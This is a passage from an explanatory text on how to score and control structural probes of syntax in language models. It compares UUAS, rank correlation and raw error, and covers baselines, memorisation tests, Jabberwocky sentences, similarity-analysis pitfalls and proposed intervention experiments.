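The gap between UUAS and Spearman correlation can be very large in longer sentences. In a chain of ten words, a probe that puts the nine edges first and orders the other 36 pairs at random has a UUAS of 100 per cent and an average Spearman correlation of 0.49. A probe that orders everything correctly except that it puts all eight pairs at distance 2 before the edges has a Spearman correlation of 0.91 but a UUAS of 11 per cent, because its spanning tree consists of those eight pairs and only one gold edge.

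UUAS also gives every edge the same weight, although some edges affect the distances far more than others. In Vigneaux and colleagues' example, *the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven*, the edge between *burned* and *forgot* lies on the path between 21 of the 45 pairs of words, while the edge between *the* and *cookies* lies on only nine. Vigneaux and colleagues computed the attachment score separately for each grammatical relation. Edges that join a main clause to an adverbial clause, like *burned*–*forgot*, were among the worst recovered, while those for passive auxiliaries, which are about equally common, were among the best. A probe can therefore have a respectable UUAS while missing edges that lie on many long paths.

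The same conflict arises in two-dimensional maps of large datasets. *DREAMS* (Kury, Kobak and Damrich, 2025) measures local structure by the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that the map keeps, and global structure by the Spearman correlation of pairwise distances. It reports both because established methods tend to do well on one and poorly on the other.

### A probe against a parser

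Hall Maudslay and colleagues produced the clearest reversal by changing nothing but the training loss. They compared Hewitt and Manning's probe with a *structured perceptron*, an older method for training parsers. Both learn a matrix $B$ and compute distances from it in the same way. If $T$ is the gold tree and $T'$ ranges over all possible trees on the same words, the parser's loss for one sentence is

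$$\sum_{(i,j) \in T} d_B(h_i, h_j) \; - \; \min_{T'} \sum_{(i,j) \in T'} d_B(h_i, h_j).$$

This is the total predicted length of the gold tree minus that of the minimum spanning tree. For Probe A, the two trees are the same, so the loss is zero. For Probe B, the gold tree's length is 2.6 and the minimum spanning tree's is 2.5, so the loss is 0.1. The edges that both trees share cancel out, so training shortens chase–cats and lengthens chase–black. No other pair contributes to the loss, whereas Hewitt and Manning's loss has a term for every pair.

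Hall Maudslay and colleagues used the last layer of multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and Universal Dependencies trees in Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. They took at most 12,000 sentences per language and tuned the number of rows, learning rate and dropout rate separately for each method.

The parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of the nine languages, by 11.1 percentage points in English, but the probe had a higher DSpr. in all nine. The parser's DSpr. was especially low in Japanese and Arabic, which Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively attributed to longer sentences. The counting argument supports this guess, since the share of word pairs that are edges shrinks as sentences get longer.

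For a third score, they turned each method's predictions into a spanning tree, counted the edges between words in that tree, and correlated these counts with the gold distances. The structural probe's lead disappeared, and the parser was ahead by 0.0006 on average over the nine languages. Most of the original gap in DSpr. therefore arose because the parser had never learned to order distances, not because its trees were worse.

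Oddly, though, the parser's better trees did not give it a clear lead on this third score. In the two small probes, the conversion raises Probe A's correlation over the six pairs from 0.74 to 1, but lowers Probe B's from 0.77 to 0.43 because one wrong edge changes four of the six distances. Most of the additional edges that the parser recovered may be ones that few paths run through, so they would affect few distances. Attachment scores for each relation would show whether this is right.

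Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS because parsing researchers know it well, it separated the two methods clearly, and they thought their results suggested that it may be easier to get distances from a good tree than a good tree from distances. One reviewer objected that a loss built around trees makes it impossible to tell whether the probe found trees on its own. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe trains on the same trees, represented as distances.

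The recommendation is sensible for testing whether the tree can be read from the vectors, but less convincing for testing Hewitt and Manning's original claim that the vectors encode the distance between *every* pair of words. Probe A fails that test despite its perfect UUAS. Hewitt and Manning also had a linguistic reason to prefer distances. In *sat on mats*, Universal Dependencies attaches *mats* to *sat* and *on* to *mats*, while other schemes attach *on* to *sat* and *mats* to *on*. A network that follows the other convention gets one of the two edges in this phrase wrong, but its distances are off by at most 1.

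### Near pairs and far pairs in other probes

White and colleagues found a similar split with a probe that replaces the straight-line distance by

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the distance levels off. They tested it on multilingual BERT in six languages. It had the best UUAS in all six but the best DSpr. in only two. In English, UUAS rose from 58.0 to 62.8 per cent compared with the linear probe, while DSpr. fell from 0.738 to 0.721.

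White and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the scores to the shape of this function. The predicted distance can never exceed 2, while tree distances can, and the gradient shrinks as two words move apart, so training concentrates on nearby words. All pairs without an edge have tree distances of 2 or more, so the loss pushes all their predicted distances up, much as if the task were only to label pairs as near or far.

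They also conclude that BERT encodes part of its syntax non-linearly, which does not follow from these scores. The new distance is an increasing function of the ordinary one, so a linear probe with the same matrix $B$ would have the same UUAS and DSpr. The new formula can only have helped by leading training to a different matrix. The experiment does show that the loss affects the two scores differently, as in the comparison with the parser.

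Whether a model beats a trivial baseline can depend on the score. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained a structural probe and a parser on ordinary English, then tested them on sentences in which made-up words replaced many of the real ones. GPT-2 beat every baseline on UUAS, which they used only for the parser. On DSpr., which they used only for the structural probe, GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 of a left-to-right chain. The two results therefore differ in the probe's loss as well as the score.

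### High correlation and growing error

Rank correlation can also disagree with error on raw values. The best recent example uses Pearson correlation, but the same problem applies to rank correlation because neither depends on the unit of measurement.

Dawes and colleagues tested six Qwen models on writing out paths through binary trees. Three were trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and three were ordinary chat models. The trees were one or two levels deep, so no two nodes were more than four edges apart. For each layer, the researchers reduced the vectors of the nodes in the model's answer to ten dimensions, then fitted a linear map to at most five dimensions by minimising the squared error of the plain distance. A second probe predicted each node's depth using *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

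The distance probe worked best on the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, with a mean squared error of 0.40 on held-out examples, compared with 1.25 for the chat model of the same size. For depth, mean squared error and rank correlation disagreed about which reasoning model had the better result. The 14-billion-parameter model had a lower error than the 1.5-billion-parameter one (0.48 against 0.52) but also a lower correlation (0.37 against 0.39).

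Dawes and colleagues then applied the probes, without retraining, to trees three or four levels deep, in which two nodes can be eight edges apart. On the problems the model solved, the correlation for distance stayed high in the middle and later layers, but the error was noticeably larger. The correlation for depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3. They suggest that distance can be read from the relative position of two nodes, whereas depth needs a stable reference to the root.

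The larger distance error has two main possible explanations. One edge may correspond to a different vector distance in deeper trees. Or the probe may be as accurate as before in relative terms, and the errors are larger because the distances are. Dawes and colleagues mention tree size as a possible cause.

A made-up probe shows how to tell these apart. Its predictions are alternately 20 per cent too long and 20 per cent too short, and each gold distance occurs once. In the last row, all predictions also shrink by 30 per cent.

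| Test trees | Mean squared error | Pearson correlation | Error at distances 1 to 4 | Best scaling factor | Error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, distances 1 to 4 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.29 |
| Deeper, distances 1 to 8, same unit | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Deeper, distances 1 to 8, shorter unit | 3.17 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.02 |

The correlation cannot distinguish the two deeper cases, but either of two checks can. One is to compare errors only at gold distances that occur in both sets of trees. The error at distances 1 to 4 stays at 0.30 if the unit is the same and more than triples if it is shorter. The other is to fit the best single scaling factor,

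$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i d_i \hat d_i}{\sum_i \hat d_i^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the gold distance of a pair and $\hat d_i$ the predicted one. A factor far from 1, together with a large fall in the error, points to a changed unit. If predictions simply level off at large distances, no single factor will remove the error, and a plot of predicted against gold distance will show the bend. Dawes and colleagues report neither check, so their results leave the cause open.

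The correlation in the table rises slightly on deeper trees even though the probe is no more accurate. *A Nondestructive Indirect Approach to Long-Term Wood Moisture Monitoring* cites a warning from the statisticians Bland and Altman that two instruments measuring the same quantity will correlate well in any sample where that quantity varies widely, whether or not their readings agree. Deeper trees have a wider range of distances, so a stable correlation on them is weaker evidence of successful transfer than it seems.

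Graph drawing offers some evidence on how often scores disagree because of scale. A drawing program places the nodes of a graph on a page so that distances on the page match path lengths, so its output is easy to compare with a probe's. *Size Should Not Matter* (2024) compared scores for layouts from three such programs. Normalised stress, a common error measure, correlated negatively with the score based on Spearman correlation, at −0.42 and −0.53 in two sets of results. After the error measure allowed for the best scaling of each drawing, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.78. *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) recommends the same correction for maps of high-dimensional data. Most of the disagreement in the graph-drawing results came from the size of the drawings, though size can vary less in a probe trained on raw error.

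### Worked answers and ablations

Scaling would not fix the weaker results that Dawes and colleagues obtained outside their artificial trees. They took 400 worked answers to school mathematics problems from each of two 14-billion-parameter models and had a language model judge which earlier steps each step relied on. New probes on the resulting graphs reached the following correlations at their best layers.

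| Model | Distance | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Chat model | 0.26 | 0.52 |

These scores are low, though above the results for shuffled labels. The best straight-line fit leaves $1 - r^2$ of the variance unexplained, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation. For distance in the reasoning model, that is 92 per cent. Some of it may come from the judge's mistakes, since no probe can predict errors in the gold graph. A strongly curved relation could also lower the Pearson correlation, and a Spearman correlation would have helped rule that out.

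On a set of questions about given hierarchies, the correlation was 0.91 for depth but only 0.37 for distance, which had a mean squared error of 7.96. This reverses the pattern on the deeper binary trees, where distance transferred better than depth. A difference in units does not explain most of the large distance error, because even the best straight-line fit would leave 86 per cent of the variance unexplained.

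Dawes and colleagues also tested whether the models use the directions that the probes found. In an *ablation*, they removed these directions from the vectors at one layer and let the model answer again. On the binary trees, this lowered the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model about as much as removing the six directions in which its vectors varied most over the whole written reasoning. On the mathematics problems that each model had originally solved, removing the distance directions lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points for the reasoning model and 33.8 for the chat model, compared with 2.7 and 6.2 points for random directions.

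The chat model had the lower distance correlation but by far the larger loss. Dawes and colleagues suspect the loss was larger because the chat model's computation is more fragile, not because it represents the structure better. Probe scores and ablation effects also diverged when they kept 50 dimensions for the probe instead of 10. The correlation rose substantially, but removing the directions the probe found changed the model's output much less.

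### Matching the score to the question

No score covers for the others, and each one can be good for a probe that fails in an obvious way.

| Question | Score | What a good score still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Which items are directly connected? | UUAS, or an edge F1 for graphs with loops | Random order among all other pairs |
| Are near and far pairs in the right order throughout? | Spearman correlation within each sentence or graph | Most edges missing from the recovered tree |
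| Does predicted distance rise in equal steps? | Pearson correlation with the gold distances | A wrong unit, or a constant added to every distance |
| Does it equal the number of edges? | Raw error on new data, without rescaling | No order at all, if the gold distances hardly vary |

On a ten-node star, a probe that predicts 1.8 for every pair has a mean squared error of 0.16, well below the best figure of Dawes and colleagues, but it doesn't distinguish edges from other pairs. Raw error should therefore be compared with the error of a constant prediction.

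The best layer also depends on the task. In the larger BERT, layer 15 is the better choice for extracting parse trees and layer 16 for comparing distances between remote words, provided that the difference between the layers persists when the sentences are resampled.

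## What a high rank correlation shows about a representation

A high rank correlation on new sentences shows that a linear map can put the distances between a network's vectors in nearly the same order as the distances in the tree. The network may represent the tree, but it may instead represent something simpler that correlates with the tree, or the probe may have contributed part of the order itself. Ruling out each alternative requires a different control.

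### Word order

Words that are close together in a sentence tend to be close together in its parse tree. In *Dogs chase black cats*, the distance between two words in the sentence has a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with their distance in the tree. Word order is also easy to recover from a network's vectors. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, trained distance probes on BERT to predict how many positions apart two words are. These probes reached a DSpr. of about 0.98, compared with 0.84 for probes of parse-tree distance.

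*Partial correlation* measures how strongly two variables are related after removing what a third explains. With $p$ for the predicted distances, $t$ for the tree and $s$ for the sentence, it is

$$r_{pt \cdot s} = \frac{r_{pt} - r_{ps}\,r_{ts}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ps}^2)(1 - r_{ts}^2)}},$$

where each $r$ on the right is the Spearman correlation of two of the lists. The example probe has a correlation of 0.93 with the tree and 0.68 with the sentence. Its partial correlation with the tree is 0.95, so word order does not explain its score.

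A high partial correlation can also be misleading. Suppose a probe's predictions are all within 0.1 of the sentence distance: 0.9 for black–cats, 1.0 for Dogs–chase, 1.1 for chase–black, 1.9 for chase–cats, 2.1 for Dogs–black and 3.0 for Dogs–cats. Its partial correlation is still 0.82 because these small deviations happen to agree with the tree. The formula rescales whatever is left after removing word order, however little that is. The *semipartial correlation* avoids this rescaling by leaving $1 - r_{ps}^2$ out of the denominator. It is 0.70 for the example probe and 0.31 for the hypothetical one.

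Both formulas remove only a straight-line relation between ranks. A more direct check compares word pairs equally far apart in the sentence. Among neighbouring words, the example probe correctly predicts a longer distance for chase–black than for Dogs–chase and black–cats. Among words two positions apart, it correctly predicts a longer one for Dogs–black than for chase–cats.

#### Sentences that separate distance and depth

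Ordinary text contains few sentences in which word order and tree distance diverge sharply. According to Vigneaux and colleagues, 90 per cent of adjectives in the Penn Treebank are at most two positions from the noun they modify, while the corresponding figure for adverbial clauses is 17. An average over ordinary sentences is therefore weak evidence about long-range relations.

In a 2025 study of syntax, Diego-Simón and colleagues tested probes on layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT, and scored them on single edges rather than by rank correlation. Besides the effect of distance in the sentence, they found that accuracy on web text fell as edges got deeper in the tree. For edges ten levels deep, the trained probes were only about as accurate as the unmodified vectors.

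Deep edges and long edges may occur in the same sentences, so the researchers also wrote sentences that vary depth and length separately. In *The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves*, every subject is next to its verb, but each clause is deeper than the one before. Accuracy declined with depth, then partly recovered in the last clause. In *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*, the deepest subject and verb are adjacent and the outermost are far apart. The probes recovered the deeper edges better, so here distance in the sentence mattered more than depth.

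Even a single phrase between the subject and verb could cause the probes to make errors. In sentences such as *The mouse by the cat moves*, the Polar Probe tended to link *moves* to both *mouse* and *cat*, and it produced more wrong parses than correct ones. BERT, which is bidirectional, was somewhat less affected. Errors were more common when *cat* agreed with the verb in number, and also when the verb was ungrammatical.

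The probes still did far better than a baseline that uses only word order, so they use more than word position. But their training may be partly at fault, because most edges in the training text connect neighbouring words. This could bias a probe towards neighbours even if the network represents distant relations well. Training on the controlled sentences would help to tell these explanations apart.

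#### Differences between grammatical relations

Vigneaux and colleagues examined how the distance between words affects a probe's recovery of 42 grammatical relations in five models, from the smaller BERT to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In BERT, the probe recovers about 17 percentage points fewer of a relation's edges when its words are typically twice as far apart as those of an otherwise similar relation. The typical distance, its spread and the variety of head words together explain 74 per cent of the variation between relations.

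Such variables have to be examined together. Relations with a wider spread of distances score lower on average, but only because their words also tend to be farther apart. In the same regression, a wider spread goes with a higher score among relations with the same typical distance, apparently because it includes more short edges.

As a control, the researchers probed a version of the language model RoBERTa that others had trained on sentences with shuffled words. The probe recovered at most 9 per cent of edges, against 82 per cent for BERT, and distance in the sentence no longer made a difference. The researchers conclude that their findings come from what the models learn about word order and not from the treebank or the score. But a randomly drawn tree achieves about 9 per cent on a 22-word sentence, and ELMo's isolated word vectors reach 27 per cent. Even a network that learned nothing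 about word order should let a probe use the identity of the words, so something else, perhaps in the probe's training, may have lowered the score.

### What the probe learns by itself

A 64-row probe on the larger BERT has more than 65,000 parameters, so it might memorise its training trees. Limisiewicz and Mareček tested this by assigning a randomly generated tree to every sentence and measuring how well the probe fitted its training data. Nothing in a sentence predicts its random tree, so the probe could fit these trees only by memorising them.

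| Quantity | Scored on | Standard probe | Orthogonal probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse-tree distance | New sentences | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Parse-tree depth | New sentences | 0.856 | 0.858 |
| Random-tree distance | Training sentences | 0.242 | 0.220 |
| Random-tree depth | Training sentences | 0.206 | 0.136 |

The second probe splits the matrix $B$ into a rotation and a scaling factor for each dimension. Any matrix can be written as a rotation, then a scaling, then a second rotation, which doesn't affect distances. The two probes can therefore represent the same distances, so any difference in memorisation must come from how they train.

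*Selectivity* is the gap between the average correlation for linguistic structures and the average for random ones. The linguistic average includes parse trees, word positions and a hierarchy of word meanings. The orthogonal constraint raised selectivity from 0.673 to 0.713, and training one rotation for all the tasks together raised it to 0.726. Most of the gain from the constraint came from depth. For distance in parse trees alone, the gap grew only from 0.601 to 0.622.

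The random-tree score for distance may overstate memorisation. If the calculation includes each word's distance to itself, which is zero in both the tree and the predictions, then predictions unrelated to the tree score $3/(n+1)$ on average in a sentence of $n$ words, ignoring ties. Averaged over lengths from 5 to 50, this is 0.146. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained a very weak probe that could only rescale the original dimensions. It scored 0.149 for random distances but 0.008 for random depths, where the calculation has no guaranteed matches. This suggests that a DSpr. of about 0.15 represents no correlation, and that the standard probe memorised less than its score of 0.242 implies.

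Random trees test only for memorisation, but a probe can also learn general rules that hold in new sentences, such as that verbs tend to be near the centre of the tree. Standard control tasks for probes, which give every word type an arbitrary label, don't test for this either. White and colleagues point out that these tasks work on individual words, so they don't suit a probe that reconstructs the tree of a whole sentence.

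#### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

A shuffled-label control tests different things depending on what the shuffling preserves. Randomly reassigning the words within each gold tree destroys every connection between the tree and the sentence, including any connection to word order. Exchanging whole trees between sentences of the same length preserves the tendency of neighbouring words to be neighbours in the tree. If a probe trained on exchanged trees still scores well on new sentences whose trees have also been exchanged, it must be using such tendencies, because the individual words no longer match their trees.

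Hall Maudslay and Cotterell use a baseline with a similar purpose. For each sentence length, it builds one tree from the edges that occur most often between word positions in the training data, and predicts that tree for every sentence of that length. The baseline ignores the words, but BERT's DSpr. was only 0.078 higher on ordinary English.

An untrained network shows how much a probe can achieve with words, positions and random mixing. This control matters a great deal for parse trees, where Hewitt and Manning's random layer scored 0.73, but it is also important when there is no probe to train. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared distances between vowels in speech models with distances based on the vowels' acoustic resonances. The median Spearman correlation was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models and 0.50 for networks with random weights. Simple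 spectral features, which involve no learning, scored 0.85. The trained models therefore led the random networks by 0.40 but the spectral features by only 0.05, so a study should report both baselines.

### Word meaning

A probe can also use the meanings of words. In *Dogs chase black cats*, the words alone suggest who chases whom. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested this with Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They took English sentences with known trees and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pronounceable made-up words in the same grammatical form. The example above might become *Frells dwope glank snibs*. The tree stays the same, so a probe that relies only on syntax should score as well as before.

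All three models tested, BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, did worse on these sentences. With the probe trained as a parser, UUAS fell by 15.4 percentage points on average. With the distance probe, BERT's lead over the position-only baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 fell slightly behind even a left-to-right chain.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that ordinary probing results do not isolate syntax, but they make no claim about how much syntax the models represent. The probes were trained only on real words, so they may have failed on made-up ones even if the network parsed the new sentences correctly. The network may also have parsed these sentences less well because it had never seen the words. Made-up words also lack some grammatical information. A reader expects an object after *chase* but can't tell whether *dwope* takes one. A fairer test would train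 the probe on some made-up words and score it on others.

By one measure, UUAS, BERT still scored 20.4 percentage points higher on the made-up words than a probe on word vectors with positions but no context. Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that how predictable a word was in its context made little difference to whether the probes recovered its edges. That result is compatible with the Jabberwocky experiment, because an unexpected real word still has a meaning and familiar grammatical patterns.

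Other results suggest that probes depend on particular words more subtly. Vigneaux and colleagues measured how varied the heads of each grammatical relation are, counting similar words as partly the same. Each additional bit of this variety lowered the share of edges recovered in BERT by about 8 percentage points. A fully abstract representation of a relation would be equally easy to read whatever words it connected. But when Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one rotation for several tasks, the dimensions selected for tree distance did not overlap with those for the hierarchy of word meanings, in which a dog is a kind of animal. BERT seems to keep that kind of meaning separate from syntax, although it is only a small part of what words contribute to a parse.

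### Similar distances from different mechanisms

Two networks with equally high scores may still process sentences differently. Neuroscientists have debated at length whether similar scores imply similar processing, because representational similarity analysis compares brains and models through the order of their distances. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built systems they knew to be different and showed that the systems' distances could still match.

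Their simplest example has items with two features. One system compares items by straight-line distance and the other by the angle between them. When birds cluster around (1, 8) and bicycles around (8, 1), the two groups are far apart by both measures, so the systems' distances correlate strongly. When the same two systems compare dogs clustered around (1, 1) with aeroplanes clustered around (8, 8), the correlation is low, because the groups are far apart in a straight line but lie in the same direction from the origin.

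In the next experiment, the researchers trained an image-recognition network on ordinary photographs in ten categories. For a second network, they added one pixel to each photograph, in a position that depended on the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had almost the same order as the distances between categories in the first network. The second network learned to rely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly when the pixel was present and near chance when it was absent. When the test images contained the pixels, the two networks' distances correlated about as well as those of two ordinarily trained networks. The correlation was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's distances.

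The same method worked with brain recordings. A network that relied on a small patch matched the activity of monkeys' visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. For human brain data, the researchers didn't need the brain's distances to choose the positions. They only had to put related categories, such as human and animal faces, close together. This makes accidental matches more plausible, because many visual properties of real objects, including colour and texture, follow the same category hierarchy.

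Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not show that a confound explains any particular published result. The experiments are also not a reason to reject similarity analysis itself. Schütt and colleagues give a good reason to study distances. If the noise is equal in all directions, the full distance matrix captures what any linear decoder could read. Some philosophers go further and hold that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations in the same system. On that view, two systems with the same distances represent the world in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the match still depends on which items the researcher compares, and that most neuroscientists want to know which properties of the world the brain responds to.

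Recent theoretical work identifies conditions under which distances reveal more about function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses networks with several linear layers, where many internal arrangements can compute the same function. In these networks, similar distances reliably indicate similar function only if additional constraints force a unique arrangement. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a more favourable result for networks that perform hard tasks well. After its procedures remove the parts of the representation that are irrelevant to the task, similarity scores rise with how well one network linearly predicts the other. A correlation cannot establish whether the conditions for either result hold. The philosopher Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, also argues that similarity analysis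 does not determine the actual mechanism.

The choice of items can matter more than the difference under study. Khaous and Wisniewski found that using a different set of the same number of vowels shifted the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average. The gap they wanted to measure, between trained models and spectral features, was only 0.055. Increasing the number of vowels from five to 28 shifted it by just 0.005. Their rankings of models, unlike their rankings of languages, were robust to such choices.

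Distance probes avoid one difficulty of brain comparisons because the gold tree is an explicit hypothesis, and Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing distances with such hypotheses. But training a probe also makes accidental matches easier to find. In the pixel experiments, the researchers had to build the confound into the images, whereas a probe is trained by searching the whole space for directions whose distances fit the tree. Two networks that both score 0.85 on newspaper sentences may get their scores from different directions, with one network's encoding parses and the other's encoding a mixture of positions and parts of speech. The best way to check is to test both networks on sentences for which these two explanations predict different orders of distances.

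### Whether the network uses the distances

A network might represent syntax without using it to produce its output. Vigneaux and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that models use the structure their probes detect. The behavioural evidence that they do is limited. The Polar Probe's distance errors did not predict wrong answers, and ablations like those in H-Probes remove everything in the chosen directions, not just the distances.

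A stronger test would change the distances and predict the effect. Suppose the probe maps a word's vector $h$ to the position $Bh$, and the experimenter wants to move it to $z'$. If no row of $B$ is a combination of the others, the smallest change that achieves this is

$$h' = h + B^{\dagger}(z' - Bh),$$

where $B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $B$. This change leaves everything the probe ignores untouched.

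In the exact arrangement of the running example, *chase* is at (0, 0, 0), *Dogs* at (1, 0, 0), *cats* at (0, 1, 0) and *black* at (0, 1, 1). Moving *black* to (0, 0, 1) puts it at a squared distance of 1 from *chase* and 2 from each of the other words. The distances now match those in a tree where *black* depends on *chase*. To reattach a longer phrase, the experimenter would shift every word in it by the new head's position minus the old head's.

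In the ambiguous sentence *The guard saw the visitor with the telescope*, either person may have the telescope. If the network uses the distances, changing its representation so that they attach *with the telescope* to *visitor* instead of *saw* should make the network more likely to answer that the visitor had the telescope, and the opposite change should make this answer less likely. Changes of the same size in random directions should have much less effect. Answers to questions that do not depend on the attachment, such as whether the guard saw anyone, should stay the same. The effect should also appear in sentences not used to train the probe or choose the layer.

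These results would show that the network uses something in the probe's subspace, but this could be direction instead of distance. A further control can distinguish the two. With a fourth dimension, *black* can move from (0, 1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 1) without changing its distance to any other word. This move is longer than the one that reattaches *black*, but it should have no effect if the network relies only on distances.

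The same method could test whether the network uses only the order of the distances. Stretching all the mapped positions by 20 per cent changes every distance but preserves their order. If the answers stayed the same after the stretch but changed when two distances swapped ranks, the network would be using the order. If the stretch also changed the answers, the network would be using the sizes of the distances too, and a rank correlation would miss that information.

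A failed intervention would be harder to interpret, because the network may store a second copy of the information outside the probe's subspace, or the representations of later words may already have incorporated it at an earlier layer. A negative result would be more convincing if it held across several layers and several ways of changing the distances.

### Misleadingly low scores

A probe can score low even when the network represents the structure. Ties in the gold distances cap the score, and the probe may read the wrong layer or the wrong token. Diego-Simón and colleagues add that a suitable prompt might bring out richer representations. The network may also have misparsed the sentence, in which case the low score is correct for that sentence but is little evidence of how the network represents sentences it parses correctly.

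Without a trained probe, irrelevant information can hide the structure. *Contravariance Theory* shows that two networks can compute the same function and still have very different raw distances, because the irrelevant part of their vectors dominates the comparison. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that in small trained networks, some features take up much more of the variance than others, so similarity scores can fail to reflect what the networks compute. A distance probe reduces this problem because its matrix can shrink the irrelevant dimensions.

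A linear map will still miss a structure that follows a curve through the space. The evidence for curved structure is mixed. The main non-linear probe of White and colleagues can't show whether the structure is curved, because it orders distances just as a linear probe with the same matrix would. Their polynomial probe can produce other orders, because its distances also depend on the lengths of the mapped vectors and the angle between them. It raised DSpr. from 0.738 to 0.764 in English and from 0.512 to 0.578 in Tamil, but lowered it in Basque, Finnish, Korean and Turkish. The gains are a better sign of curved structure than the main probe's higher UUAS, though differences in training could also explain them.

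Vigneaux and colleagues tested one source of curvature, the step in which many networks divide each vector by its own spread before using it. No fixed linear map can reproduce this step. Probing GPT-2's vectors before or after it made almost no difference (best UUAS of 77.6 and 77.4 per cent), so any important curvature in GPT-2 would have to come from something else.

Hyperbolic probes are worth trying because trees fit naturally into curved spaces. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) test a separate question, whether a network's own distances are tree-like, on ten models. They take four items, divide them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways, and add the distances within the pairs. Their measure is half the difference between the two largest sums, divided by the greatest distance in the set. In a tree, the two largest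 sums are always equal, as they are for the words of the running example, where the sums are 2, 4 and 4.

They report that distances are least tree-like in the middle layers and become more tree-like at the end. The numbers are doubtful, because the measure as defined cannot exceed 0.29 for straight-line distances, but the reported medians are mostly between 0.4 and 1. Even if the comparison between layers is correct, it does not predict where a probe will fail, because the measure covers the whole space and a tree may occupy only a few directions. Syntactic probes often do best in the middle layers, where distances are reported to be least tree-like.

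A fair comparison would give linear, polynomial and hyperbolic probes the same training data and tune each of them equally. It would also repeat every control for each type, since a more flexible probe can memorise more and exploit word order in more ways. A higher score is evidence of a curved code only if the scores on random trees and untrained networks do not also rise.

### The strongest claim a score supports

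Suppose a distance probe scores 0.85 on new sentences. It clearly outperforms a position-only baseline, a probe on isolated word vectors and a probe on an untrained copy of the same network. It keeps its lead when related words are far apart, and on made-up words after training on others. A claim about the representation is then justified: *for sentences of this kind, training has arranged the vectors at this layer so that one linear map recovers the approximate order of tree distances, beyond what word positions and the identity of the words provide.*

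The claim holds only against the alternative explanations that the controls tested. If parts of speech could explain the order, for example, the researcher would also need a baseline that predicts distances from parts of speech and positions together. The claim is also only that information about these distances is available in the representation. To show that the network relies on the distances to interpret a sentence, the researcher would need an intervention that changes the interpretation in the predicted direction.
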